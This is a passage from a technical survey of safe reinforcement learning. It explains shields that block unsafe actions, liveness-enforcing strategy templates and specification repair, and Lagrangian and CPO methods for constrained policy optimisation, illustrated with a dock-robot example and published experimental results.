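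The shield predicts the system's movements with Gaussian processes, statistical models that return an expected value and an uncertainty, which is large where there are few data. Before each step, the shield predicts the result of executing the learner's action and then following the backup controller for N steps. For each predicted step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe region and the last lies within the invariant set, the system executes the learner's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. Hsu and colleagues' supervisor also simulates an action followed by a trusted policy, but Goodall and Belardinelli's method doesn't need an accurate simulator. The learner improves its policy on short simulated runs in the learned model, where violations do no harm.

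By the safety theorem, if the run starts in the invariant set and the check at step t is wrong with probability at most εₜ, the probability that the system becomes unsafe is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the system stays safe with probability at least 0.9.

The checks are this reliable only under several assumptions. The dynamics must be smooth, meaning that nearby states behave similarly. The models' uncertainty must be well calibrated, so that it covers their actual errors. The predicted states must roughly follow a normal distribution, which excludes cases with two separate groups of outcomes, such as a wheel that either grips or slips. Early in training, the models were not calibrated and the system violated its constraints. At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli observed no violations in any of the ten environments.

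The ellipsoids also seem too small for the stated guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli set their size using the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives a radius of about 3.7 standard deviations for εₜ = 0.0001. In two dimensions, about 0.1% of outcomes fall outside an ellipse of that size, ten times the permitted share, and in 11 dimensions about a quarter do. Many of these outcomes may still be safe, but the proof needs larger ellipsoids.

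The backup controller determines how much the learner can do. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state, the shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot received all 1,000 points available for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set, and note that finding large invariant sets for such robots is an open problem.

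### Learning the backup policy as well

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a ready-made backup controller in systems with finitely many states. Its method handles regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can detect. For example, one rule in the video game Seaquest is that a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. Detecting violations of this rule takes an automaton with 31 states.

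RECREG trains two policies on the product MDP. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of a violation. At step t, the shield executes the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold εₜ. Otherwise, the backup policy acts, and RECREG sets the task policy's value for the rejected action to 0. Since rewards are never negative, rejected actions never have higher values than permitted ones.

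The thresholds must add up to at most ε to keep the total risk within ε. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) for infinite runs, but these thresholds become strict very quickly. With ε = 0.19, the threshold is 0.116 at step 0 and 0.029 at step 1, when the dock robot first reaches the corridor. The shield therefore blocks *fast* on every trip, although the violation-budget shield allows two fast moves for the same total risk. In practice, they recommend keeping a running budget instead. After each step, they subtract the immediate risk from the budget and divide by the probability of survival. The first fast move leaves a budget of (0.19 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.1, as in the violation-budget shield.

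What RECREG guarantees depends on what the designer knows:

- In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the policy is safe from the first step.
- In model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities, and the guarantee begins only when it has enough samples of every state and action. For the dock robot with an error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 200,000 tries of each action, up to a constant factor. About 20,000 of the tries of *fast* would end in the pit.
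- In model-free mode, the program learns the risks directly, and the proof covers only what it converges to.

The last two modes also assume that if an action is too risky, this becomes apparent within a known number of steps, H. If H = 100, a robot whose battery runs out 500 steps after a wrong turn would violate this assumption. The shield would detect no risk in the turn and allow it.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared exact mode with the violation-budget shield on four tasks. Each cell gives the average return, then the observed probability of staying safe.

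| Task | Required safety | RECREG | Violation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

Each method missed the required probability once, by no more than the reported error. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, even though only the violation-budget shield can provably match the best safe policy. This is probably because an agent with a violation budget must learn to divide it among all possible next states, while RECREG's agent only has to choose an action.

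### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, a shield can't check them one by one, and there may be no action that meets all the requirements. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield proper if it can always find a safe action. Before deployment, they use a solver for logical formulas to check that every possible observation has at least one action that satisfies the specification. If any observation has none, the designer has to change the requirements or the system.

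During use, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot moves along a line and must not go below position 0. If it is at 0.5 and proposes a step of −0.7, the shield changes the step to −0.5. A shield that could choose only from a few fixed actions might have had to stop the robot.

Requirements that refer to the past can make the solver's problem undecidable, so the program might never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dividing space into finitely many regions and limiting how many future steps the requirement covers. Their shield can then enforce a rule such as "don't return to this region within the next i steps", which keeps the robot from going in circles.

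In a test of the shield, a robot had to reach a target among unknown obstacles using only distance measurements. Without a shield, the trained policy still collided in 1.2% of runs. The robot sets its turn and movement directly at each step, so the shield can predict the next position and only has to rule out a collision one step ahead. This requires the safety-relevant dynamics to be known and deterministic. If a wheel slips, the robot may end up somewhere other than the predicted position and collide, even though the solver has proved that a safe action always exists.

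### The robot that never leaves the dock

All of these shields allow a dock robot to wait forever and never reach the goal. In the safety game, waiting keeps the robot in the winning region, so a minimally interfering shield has to allow it. With a violation budget, the robot can wait with α(d) = q at every step and never use any of the budget. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it waits, a shielded learner will converge to waiting forever.

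## Shields that also enforce progress

Safety shields let the dock robot wait forever, because no single wait violates GF g and only the infinite sequence of waits does.

### Why no shield permits every live policy

When safety must hold with certainty, one shield can permit every safe policy and block all the others, but liveness has no such shield in general. Suppose the slow action always succeeds. A robot that waits 10 steps after each delivery and then goes satisfies GF g, and so does one that waits a million steps. A shield that permits all such policies must permit another wait after any number of waits, so it also permits waiting forever. A limit of 1,000 waits would enforce GF g, but a limit of 1,001 would also enforce it and block less.

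The same problem affects every shield that lists the permitted actions after each history. Such a shield can exclude a run only by blocking one of its actions after a finite prefix. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the runs it permits therefore form a safety property. If all these runs satisfy GF g, the shield enforces something stronger than GF g, such as a limit on waiting.

In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz studied this problem in parity games, two-player games that can express every omega-regular property. There may be no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all the others. But they show that there is always a winning strategy that includes the behaviours of every memoryless winning strategy, meaning one that uses only the current state. Such a strategy can still be very restrictive. The dock robot's only memoryless winning strategy is to always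 go, so a shield could meet this standard without ever letting the robot wait.

A designer can build a shield that only keeps the goal reachable and leaves the learner to get there, or one that also pushes the learner towards the goal.

### Keeping the goal reachable

Suppose the dock has a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. A safety shield lets the robot enter, because nothing bad happens inside. A shield for the whole specification G¬x ∧ GF g must keep the robot out, because no policy can reach the goal from there. To build this shield, the designer computes the specification's winning region and blocks every action that might leave it.

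For an arbitrary LTL formula, this computation can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose name is short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form

(Iₑ ∧ G Tₑ ∧ GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (Iₛ ∧ G Tₛ ∧ GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₙ).

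The left side contains the assumptions about the environment: an initial condition Iₑ, a rule Tₑ that holds at every step, and events A₁ to Aₘ that keep happening. The right side contains the guarantees about the system, with the same structure. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions.

GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of game states, although each additional Boolean variable doubles that number. The algorithm finds the largest set of states in which the system can always make progress towards each of its goals in turn. The system may fail to reach a goal only if one of the events A₁ to Aₘ has stopped happening, since the assumptions are then false.

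Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a mine pump, a standard example in the field. The environment controls whether the water is high and whether there is methane, and the system controls the pump. The system has two guarantees:

- G(highwater → X pump): after high water, the pump is on.
- G(methane → X ¬pump): after methane, the pump is off, because it could cause an explosion.

The designer assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water down, and that high water and methane never occur together. Under these assumptions, the two guarantees never conflict. The shield switches the pump on after high water and off after methane, and otherwise lets the learner decide. The learner can, for example, pump early while electricity is cheap, unlike a fixed controller that pumps only after high water.

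As long as the assumptions hold, the agent always has a permitted action, and a strategy that reaches all the goals exists from every state it visits. However, Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield does not enforce the liveness part. This makes little difference in the mine, because the rule for high water already forces the pump to run. It matters in their second example, Seaquest, where a submarine should rescue divers and must never run out of oxygen. The shield keeps every diver within reach but does not force the submarine to rescue any of them.

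### Repairing a specification

If high water and methane do occur together, the pump must be both on and off at the next step. The system has then left the winning region, and the shield has no defined behaviour. Georgescu and colleagues respond with a repair loop:

1. A monitor compares each step with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails.
2. The program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples.
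3. A synthesis tool tests whether the original guarantees are still realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, the program goes straight to step 5.
4. If they aren't, the tool returns a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The program weakens the guarantees so that this strategy no longer causes one. It repeats this with new counter-strategies until the specification is realizable.
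5. The program builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine example, step 2 removes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. Step 3 then fails because the environment can make the guarantees conflict. Step 4 weakens the first guarantee to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so the pump stays off in the step after methane is present.

Realizability tests can also reveal assumptions that the designer forgot to state. Suppose the designer adds the liveness goal that high water always recedes eventually. After the repair, this goal is unrealizable, because methane could persist forever and keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues therefore add the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which promises repeated periods of two steps without methane. (They write that the goal is unrealizable even under the original assumptions, but those rule out high water during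 methane.)

Because this is a liveness assumption, the monitor can never detect a violation. It can only warn the operator that no methane-free period has occurred for many steps. The repair loop therefore responds only to broken rules about single steps.

### What a guarantee is worth if it can be weakened

The original guarantees applied only if high water and methane never coincided. Once they do, the old specification requires nothing of the system, so a repaired one is an improvement. The program also records each change in readable form, so an operator can see which guarantee was withdrawn and why.

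The designer can't know in advance which guarantees the repair will preserve. The soundness theorem ensures that the repaired specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the observed run, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than the originals. A guarantee that is always true, and so requires nothing, meets these conditions. The search tries milder changes first, but it can end with such a guarantee if they all fail.

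Logic alone also doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. In the mine, letting the pump run despite methane whenever the water is high would resolve the conflict equally well. Georgescu and colleagues keep the methane rule because they judge an explosion worse than a flood. A designer who relies on automatic repair should make such judgements before deployment and mark the guarantees that the program may never weaken.

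A repair may also come too late. In the Seaquest experiment, the designer assumes that a submerged submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but the rate doubles once 48 units are left. The maximum depth is 92 and the submarine rises 4 per step, so it can always surface within 23 steps, using at most 46 units at the doubled rate. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead, a submarine at maximum depth could not have surfaced in time, and the repaired specification could have covered that situation only by giving up the oxygen guarantee.

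In the repair record that Georgescu and colleagues print for this experiment, the program deletes two of the rescue goals, which are liveness goals, and keeps the oxygen rule. At the faster rate, a full tank of 64 units lasts 16 + 24 = 40 steps, while a return trip to the maximum depth takes 46, so the deepest divers are out of reach. The deletion is reasonable, but it means that a "liveness-preserving" shield preserves only the liveness goals that remain compatible with safety.

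### Strategy templates

To make the agent reach the goal, a designer needs a description of live behaviour that doesn't fix how long the agent may wait. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, provide one. A strategy template places three kinds of condition on the edges of the game graph, which correspond to state-action pairs in an MDP:

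- The agent never takes an unsafe edge.
- The agent takes a co-live edge only finitely often.
- If the agent visits the starting states of a live group infinitely often, it takes edges from that group infinitely often.

For the dock robot, choosing *fast* in the corridor is unsafe, and choosing *go* at the dock forms a live group on its own. This template lets the robot wait for any finite number of steps, but not forever. If the robot eventually had to stop using an old charger, using it would be a co-live edge, which the robot could still take any finite number of times.

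A live group can contain several edges. If two corridors lead from the dock to the goal, the group contains both, and the robot may use either. If one corridor closes, the robot can use the other without a new computation.

For a Büchi condition, the algorithm first collects the states from which every path leads to a marked state. It then finds the states from which the agent can step into this collection, makes those steps a live group, adds the states to the collection and repeats. If *slow* always succeeded, the algorithm would find *slow* in the corridor first and then *go* at the dock. The running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of edges, the same bound as for solving the game.

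The unsafe edges alone describe every safe strategy, but live groups exclude some strategies that would keep reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can ask a colleague for a lift, and the colleague either drives it to the goal or sends it back to the dock. A robot that asks first and drives itself after every refusal will keep reaching the goal. But if the colleague always agrees, the robot never drives itself, so its strategy doesn't follow the template.

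Templates also make it easy to add goals later, because the program can compute a template for each goal and combine them. Two templates conflict if, for example, every exit from some state becomes unsafe or co-live. The program then requires the agent to eventually stop visiting that state, and recomputes. This method can miss solutions, and the exact problem is NP-complete even for two parity conditions. In their 2023 experiments, though, Anand and colleagues found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

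### From a template to a shield

A template doesn't say what to do at a particular step. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, turn it into a shield for a policy that has already finished training. STARs is short for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". The designer needs the transition graph but not the probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy. The policy must give every action a positive probability, and the shield adjusts these probabilities before each choice:

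1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. From the probability of each co-live action, subtract γ times the number of times the agent has taken it.
3. To the probability of each action in a live group, add γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. Replace negative values with 0 and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Then remove every action whose probability is at most θ, and rescale again.

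The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the pressure to make progress builds, and the threshold θ determines when progress becomes mandatory. For example, if the robot uses the old charger with probability 0.3 and γ = 0.1, this probability drops to 0 after three uses.

Suppose the dock robot has learned to collect a reward for waiting and chooses *go* with probability only 0.02. Let γ and θ both be 0.1. After k idle visits to the dock, the probability of *go* before the threshold applies is

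(0.02 + 0.1k) / (1 + 0.1k).

This is 0.11 at k = 1, 0.35 at k = 5 and 0.51 at k = 10. At k = 88, the probability of *wait* has fallen to 0.98/9.8 = 0.1, so the threshold removes it and the robot must go. The counter then returns to 0, even if the slow attempt fails.

The threshold can also delay progress. At k = 0, the probability of *go* is 0.02, which is below θ, so the shield removes *go* and the robot always waits at least once. Avoiding this requires a θ below 0.02.

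The robot almost never reaches the limit of 88. It waits about four times on average before each trip, and the probability of 88 idle visits in a row is about 10⁻⁵⁹. The threshold matters for the proof because it makes *go* certain rather than very likely. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, shows that a live group's counter never exceeds (1/θ − 1)/γ, provided this bound is at least 1. Here that bound is 90, slightly above the exact limit.

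### Why the guarantee at the dock is almost sure

The correctness theorem guarantees that the shielded policy satisfies the specification from any state in the winning region. It does so surely or almost surely, depending on the game from which the designer computes the template.

No policy for the dock robot achieves sure satisfaction, because every slow attempt might fail. The winning region of the game for sure satisfaction is therefore empty, so there is no template to enforce.

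In the game for almost-sure satisfaction, the outcomes stay random, and the winning region contains the dock, the corridor and the goal. The shield ensures that on every possible run the robot makes infinitely many slow attempts and never chooses *fast*, so it reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities, but the guarantee no longer holds if the graph includes a route to the goal that doesn't exist.

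Once a safety shield has removed *fast*, a robot that always chooses *go* with probability 0.02 satisfies GF g almost surely, even without counters. Anand and colleagues make the same point about every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. However, these probabilities must not shrink towards 0. If the robot chose *go* with probability 1/4 at first, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on after each wait, it would have a 58% chance of never leaving the dock. The counters prevent this. For ordinary policies, they mainly affect how often the robot reaches the goal.

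### Reward and delay

Under the near-optimality theorem, for any ε > 0, suitable values of γ and θ keep the shielded policy's reward within ε of the original policy's. For discounted reward, every state must lie in the winning region. The designer can arrange this by training the policy with a safety shield that keeps it in that region. For average reward, the whole system must also be an end component in which the agent can satisfy the specification. Otherwise, the system might contain two regions that the agent can't leave, and a shield that ignores rewards could steer the agent into the one with lower reward.

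Without *fast*, the dock robot meets both conditions. The table assumes a reward of 1 for each wait, so the average reward equals the share of time spent waiting.

| Shield | Average waits before each trip | Share of time waiting | Steps per delivery | Forced to go after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks *fast* only | 49 | 95% | 103 | never |
| γ = 0.001, θ = 0.01 | 25 | 91% | 56 | 97,000 waits |
| γ = 0.1, θ = 0.1 | 4.1 | 62% | 13 | 88 waits |

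To keep the reward close to the original, the designer must make γ and θ small, which raises the limit on waiting. The theorem therefore guarantees both progress and near-optimal reward only because it does not address delay.

Even the limit in the last column applies only to waiting at the dock, not to the time between deliveries, because the robot can fail any number of slow attempts in a row. Anand and colleagues prove that suitable parameters achieve any required frequency of goal visits up to one visit per |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states, but the result covers only sure satisfaction. Even a robot that never waits at the dock needs five steps per delivery on average. If *slow* succeeded with probability 0.01, it would need 201 steps, and no choice of γ could reduce that number.

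The designer can change γ while the robot is running. A low value lets the robot follow its trained policy most of the time, and a higher one makes it hurry, for example when its battery is low. With discounted reward, the designer can keep γ low early on, when rewards count most, and raise it later, losing almost no reward.

### Experiments with STARs

Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off in FactoryBot, a set of 383 random square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The robot's policy maximised average reward without accounting for the region that the specification required the robot to keep visiting. This region was far from the rewarding cells in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

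As γ rose, the robot visited the required region more often and earned less reward. Both effects were steeper in the grids where the region was far away, since each visit took longer. Anand and colleagues also tried making the original policy more random. This kept the guarantee, but the robot wandered the whole grid and reached the region only by chance. At similar reward, STARs produced far more visits than this did, and adding randomness could never raise the number of visits much.

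The results show that the counters direct the robot efficiently, but the liveness guarantee depends on the proof. The comparison is weak because the code for the closest earlier method, which used a fixed level of enforcement, was not publicly available.

Computing the shield is feasible for fairly large models. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it took about an hour for a model with 2.2 million states.

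Anand and colleagues also tried STARs where the theorem doesn't apply. In the simulation LunarLander, a spacecraft with eight continuous state variables had to land on a randomly placed pad. They built the shield from a 60-by-60 grid of positions and treated each action as moving the craft by one cell, which ignores its speed and tilt. Across 200 starting situations, the craft landed on the pad in 10.5% of runs without a shield, 31% with a safety shield that forbade landing elsewhere, and 87% with STARs. The crude graph was evidently enough to guide the craft usefully, but the shield is only a heuristic when the graph is wrong.

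### Deadlines instead of open-ended progress

A designer who can't accept unlimited delay can require the robot to reach the goal at least once every 50 steps. This requirement is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it by blocking actions, provided the robot can meet the requirement in that system.

The dock robot can't guarantee that it will always meet its deadline. Even if it never waits, it misses the deadline whenever 24 slow attempts in a row fail after a delivery. This happens about once in 17 million deliveries. Over an infinite run, the robot can satisfy GF g almost surely, but it will also almost surely miss any fixed deadline at some point. For a mission of a million deliveries, the probability of a missed deadline is about 6%, which a designer could set as a violation budget.

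Deadlines work better when the robot's progress doesn't depend on chance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers robots that can set their velocity directly, up to a known maximum speed. Its specifications use signal temporal logic, whose operators have time limits, as in "visit the charger at least once every 60 seconds". The charger may move unpredictably, as long as its top speed is known.

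For a single visit, the shield keeps this quantity from falling below 0:

time left − (distance + charger's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

Suppose the robot has 30 seconds left to reach a charger that is 12 metres away and can move at 0.2 metres per second. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 12 + 0.2 × 30 = 18 metres. If its top speed is 1 metre per second and wind can slow it by 0.1 metres per second, this takes 20 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds to spare. The learner can explore freely while there is spare time, but as it runs out, the shield corrects the learner's commands to steer the robot to the charger. If the robot has to make several visits, the method finds a feasible order and adds up the worst-case distances.

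This shield enforces the visits from the first training episode onward, whereas STARs is applied after training. But the designer must know the speed limits and a bound on the disturbance, and the specification covers episodes of fixed length. Yüksel and colleagues leave a full treatment of robots with more complicated dynamics to future work.

In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, Wang and Zhu guarantee repeated progress without a shield, by proving in advance that the learned policies achieve it. In one of their examples, a car must shuttle between positions A and B forever. The program trains one policy for each direction. A verifier then proves that the first policy takes the car from any state in a region around A to a region around B within a fixed number of steps, and that the second policy brings it back in the same way. Because each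 trip ends in a region where the next policy is known to work, the car can repeat the cycle forever, and each round trip takes at most the sum of the two step limits.

The guarantee is sure rather than almost sure, and it limits the delay. It requires the dynamics to be known and the disturbances to stay within known bounds, so that no sequence of disturbances can make a trip fail. The slow action at the dock violates this condition because chance alone can send the robot back on every attempt.

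## Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation trains an agent to maximise reward while trying to keep its expected cost within a limit. The method needs only that limit and a cost the agent can observe, such as 1 for every collision. By contrast, building a shield requires a transition graph or a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, and the designer may have neither for a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables.

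### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. With a single cost, the problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_R(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] is its expected discounted cost, and d is the limit.

If the system is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming solves this problem exactly, and Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs is the standard reference. The variables form the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Reward and cost are both linear in ρ:

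- Maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).
- Keep Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.
- For every state s, require Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s′, a′, s), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′.
- Require ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The third condition balances visits to s against starts in s and arrivals from elsewhere. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves an identity that implies every policy satisfies this condition. The policy recovered from a solution chooses a in s with probability equal to ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

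Suppose the dock robot again receives a reward of 1 each time it visits the goal, with γ = 0.9, but now also incurs a cost of 1 when it lands in the pit. Always going slowly earns 1.76 at no cost, and always going fast earns 2.12 at a cost of 0.236. With a cost limit of 0.1, the linear programme returns a policy that chooses fast with probability 0.33 on every visit to the corridor, which earns 1.91 at a cost of exactly 0.1. Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may have no optimal policy that is deterministic.

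### The Lagrangian method

When the probabilities are unknown or the system is too large for a linear programme, the usual approach is to turn the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using the penalised reward r − λc.
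2. Estimate J_C from runs of the new policy.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The price therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

For the dock robot, going fast increases reward by 0.363 and cost by 0.236, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.363/0.236 = 1.54. Suppose the cost limit is 0.1, λ starts at 0, η is 1 and the learner finds the best policy for each λ. The robot goes fast for the first 12 updates, until λ has risen to 1.63. It then switches to slow, λ drops below 1.54, and it switches back. In the long run it uses the fast policy in 42% of updates. The average cost over all updates approaches 0.1, but neither policy is right by itself, because the fast one exceeds the limit by 0.136 and the slow one has zero cost, leaving the whole allowance unused.

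Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so the right multiplier gives the Lagrangian the same optimal value as the original problem. For the dock robot, λ = 1.54 gives this value, 1.76 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 1.91. But with that multiplier, fast, slow and every mixture of them have the same value, so the learner can't tell from the multiplier how often to go fast.

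A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, which adds a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that step 3 is what engineers call integral control, because λ is in effect a running sum of past violations. λ keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the policy is improving. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is at its peak, and the policy becomes too cautious. Once λ has come down, the cost rises above the limit again.

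Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. The result is PID control.

### PPO-Lagrangian, the common baseline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for reward and one for cost and trains on

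(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

The division keeps the updates from growing with λ. The rest of PPO stays the same, which helps explain why many researchers use PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline.

Results depend heavily on the settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the SafePO software library, shows a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Under the plain update rule, an episode with a cost of 50 would then raise the multiplier λ to 0.876 in one step. OmniSafe's guide, also titled *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can reduce reward, while smaller values can cause constraint violations.

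*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, includes tasks in which a robot must obey a speed limit. In early tests on these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than unconstrained PPO.

Spoor and colleagues examined eight of these tasks in 2,480 training runs. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost, and then tested two methods for updating the multiplier automatically. The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training in the four navigation tasks.

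| Task | Standard update, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Standard update, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

The standard update met the stricter limit in every task but slightly exceeded the looser limit in three tasks. PID exceeded the stricter limit in three tasks and the looser limit in one. In the Goal task with a limit of 10, PID achieved a return of 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the standard update, but only by incurring almost three times the permitted cost. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently better. However, they set PID's derivative gain to 0, so they didn't test the term meant to anticipate violations.

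### Newer ways to set the multiplier

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It estimates how noise and policy changes together affect the cost and adjusts λ to compensate. It also starts with a limit near the current cost and tightens it gradually, because enforcing the final limit at once causes large swings.

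They measured how much of training each method spent above the cost limit in two driving tasks.

| Method, combined with PPO | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% |

The lowest violation rates during training, 29% and 34%, came from combining ADRC with TRPO, a different policy-gradient method. This is a clear improvement, but the learner still violates the constraint for about a third of training. The finished policies also violated the constraint. In a swimming task, the rate was 14% for PPO with ADRC, compared with 28% for PID. Zhang and colleagues' stability analysis covers a simplified model of how the cost responds to λ, not the training of a neural network.

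*Algorithm distillation* trains a network to imitate a learning process, so it can improve from one episode to the next without changing its weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this with a multiplier that keeps changing after deployment. The multiplier's cap, found by testing fixed multipliers on training tasks, ranges from 1 in one environment to 30 in two others. In the navigation and speed-limit tasks, the multiplier rose to a peak within the first three episodes, while the agent was still learning how much caution it needed, and then declined slowly.

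### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training, not just the final one, close to the limit. At each update, CPO computes a new multiplier from the current policy's data instead of accumulating one over time.

The difficulty is that the cost of a new policy depends on which states that policy will visit, and the learner only has data from the old one. CPO therefore estimates the new cost as

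J_C(π_old) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. This is accurate only if the two policies are similar. CPO ensures this with a trust region, which limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policies to δ.

Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the implementation approximates it:

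1. Run the current policy and estimate its excess cost, J_C − d, and the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the network's parameters.
2. Replace reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. Find the step that increases reward the most while keeping the approximate cost within the limit and the step within the trust region.
3. If no such step exists, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as possible.
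4. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

For the exact update, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the cost could exceed the limit by 14. The bound does not rule out substantial violations, although actual violations can be much smaller.

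Even this bound isn't guaranteed for the implementation, because it solves an approximate problem and the check in step 4 uses the same kind of sampled estimate as the update. The recovery step is necessary because the policy can end up outside the limit. Achiam and colleagues also describe a version that would guarantee that every policy satisfies the constraint if the first one does, but its steps are too small to be practical. To leave a margin for error, they add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

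In the 2017 CPO experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all environments. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end but not throughout training. When it was used to train a four-legged robot, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 iterations, and then jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. With a penalty of 1, the same robot incurred a huge cost, and with a penalty of 5 it earned no reward.

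The later tests in *Safety-Gymnasium* also found oscillations in both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with larger ones in PPO-Lagrangian.

Several methods build on CPO. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) takes a step that improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the approximate constraint. Others change the constraint, because a limit on the expected discounted cost can allow policies that are certain to fail.

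### What an expected discounted cost leaves out

The dock robot that always goes fast falls into the pit with probability 1. Its expected discounted cost is

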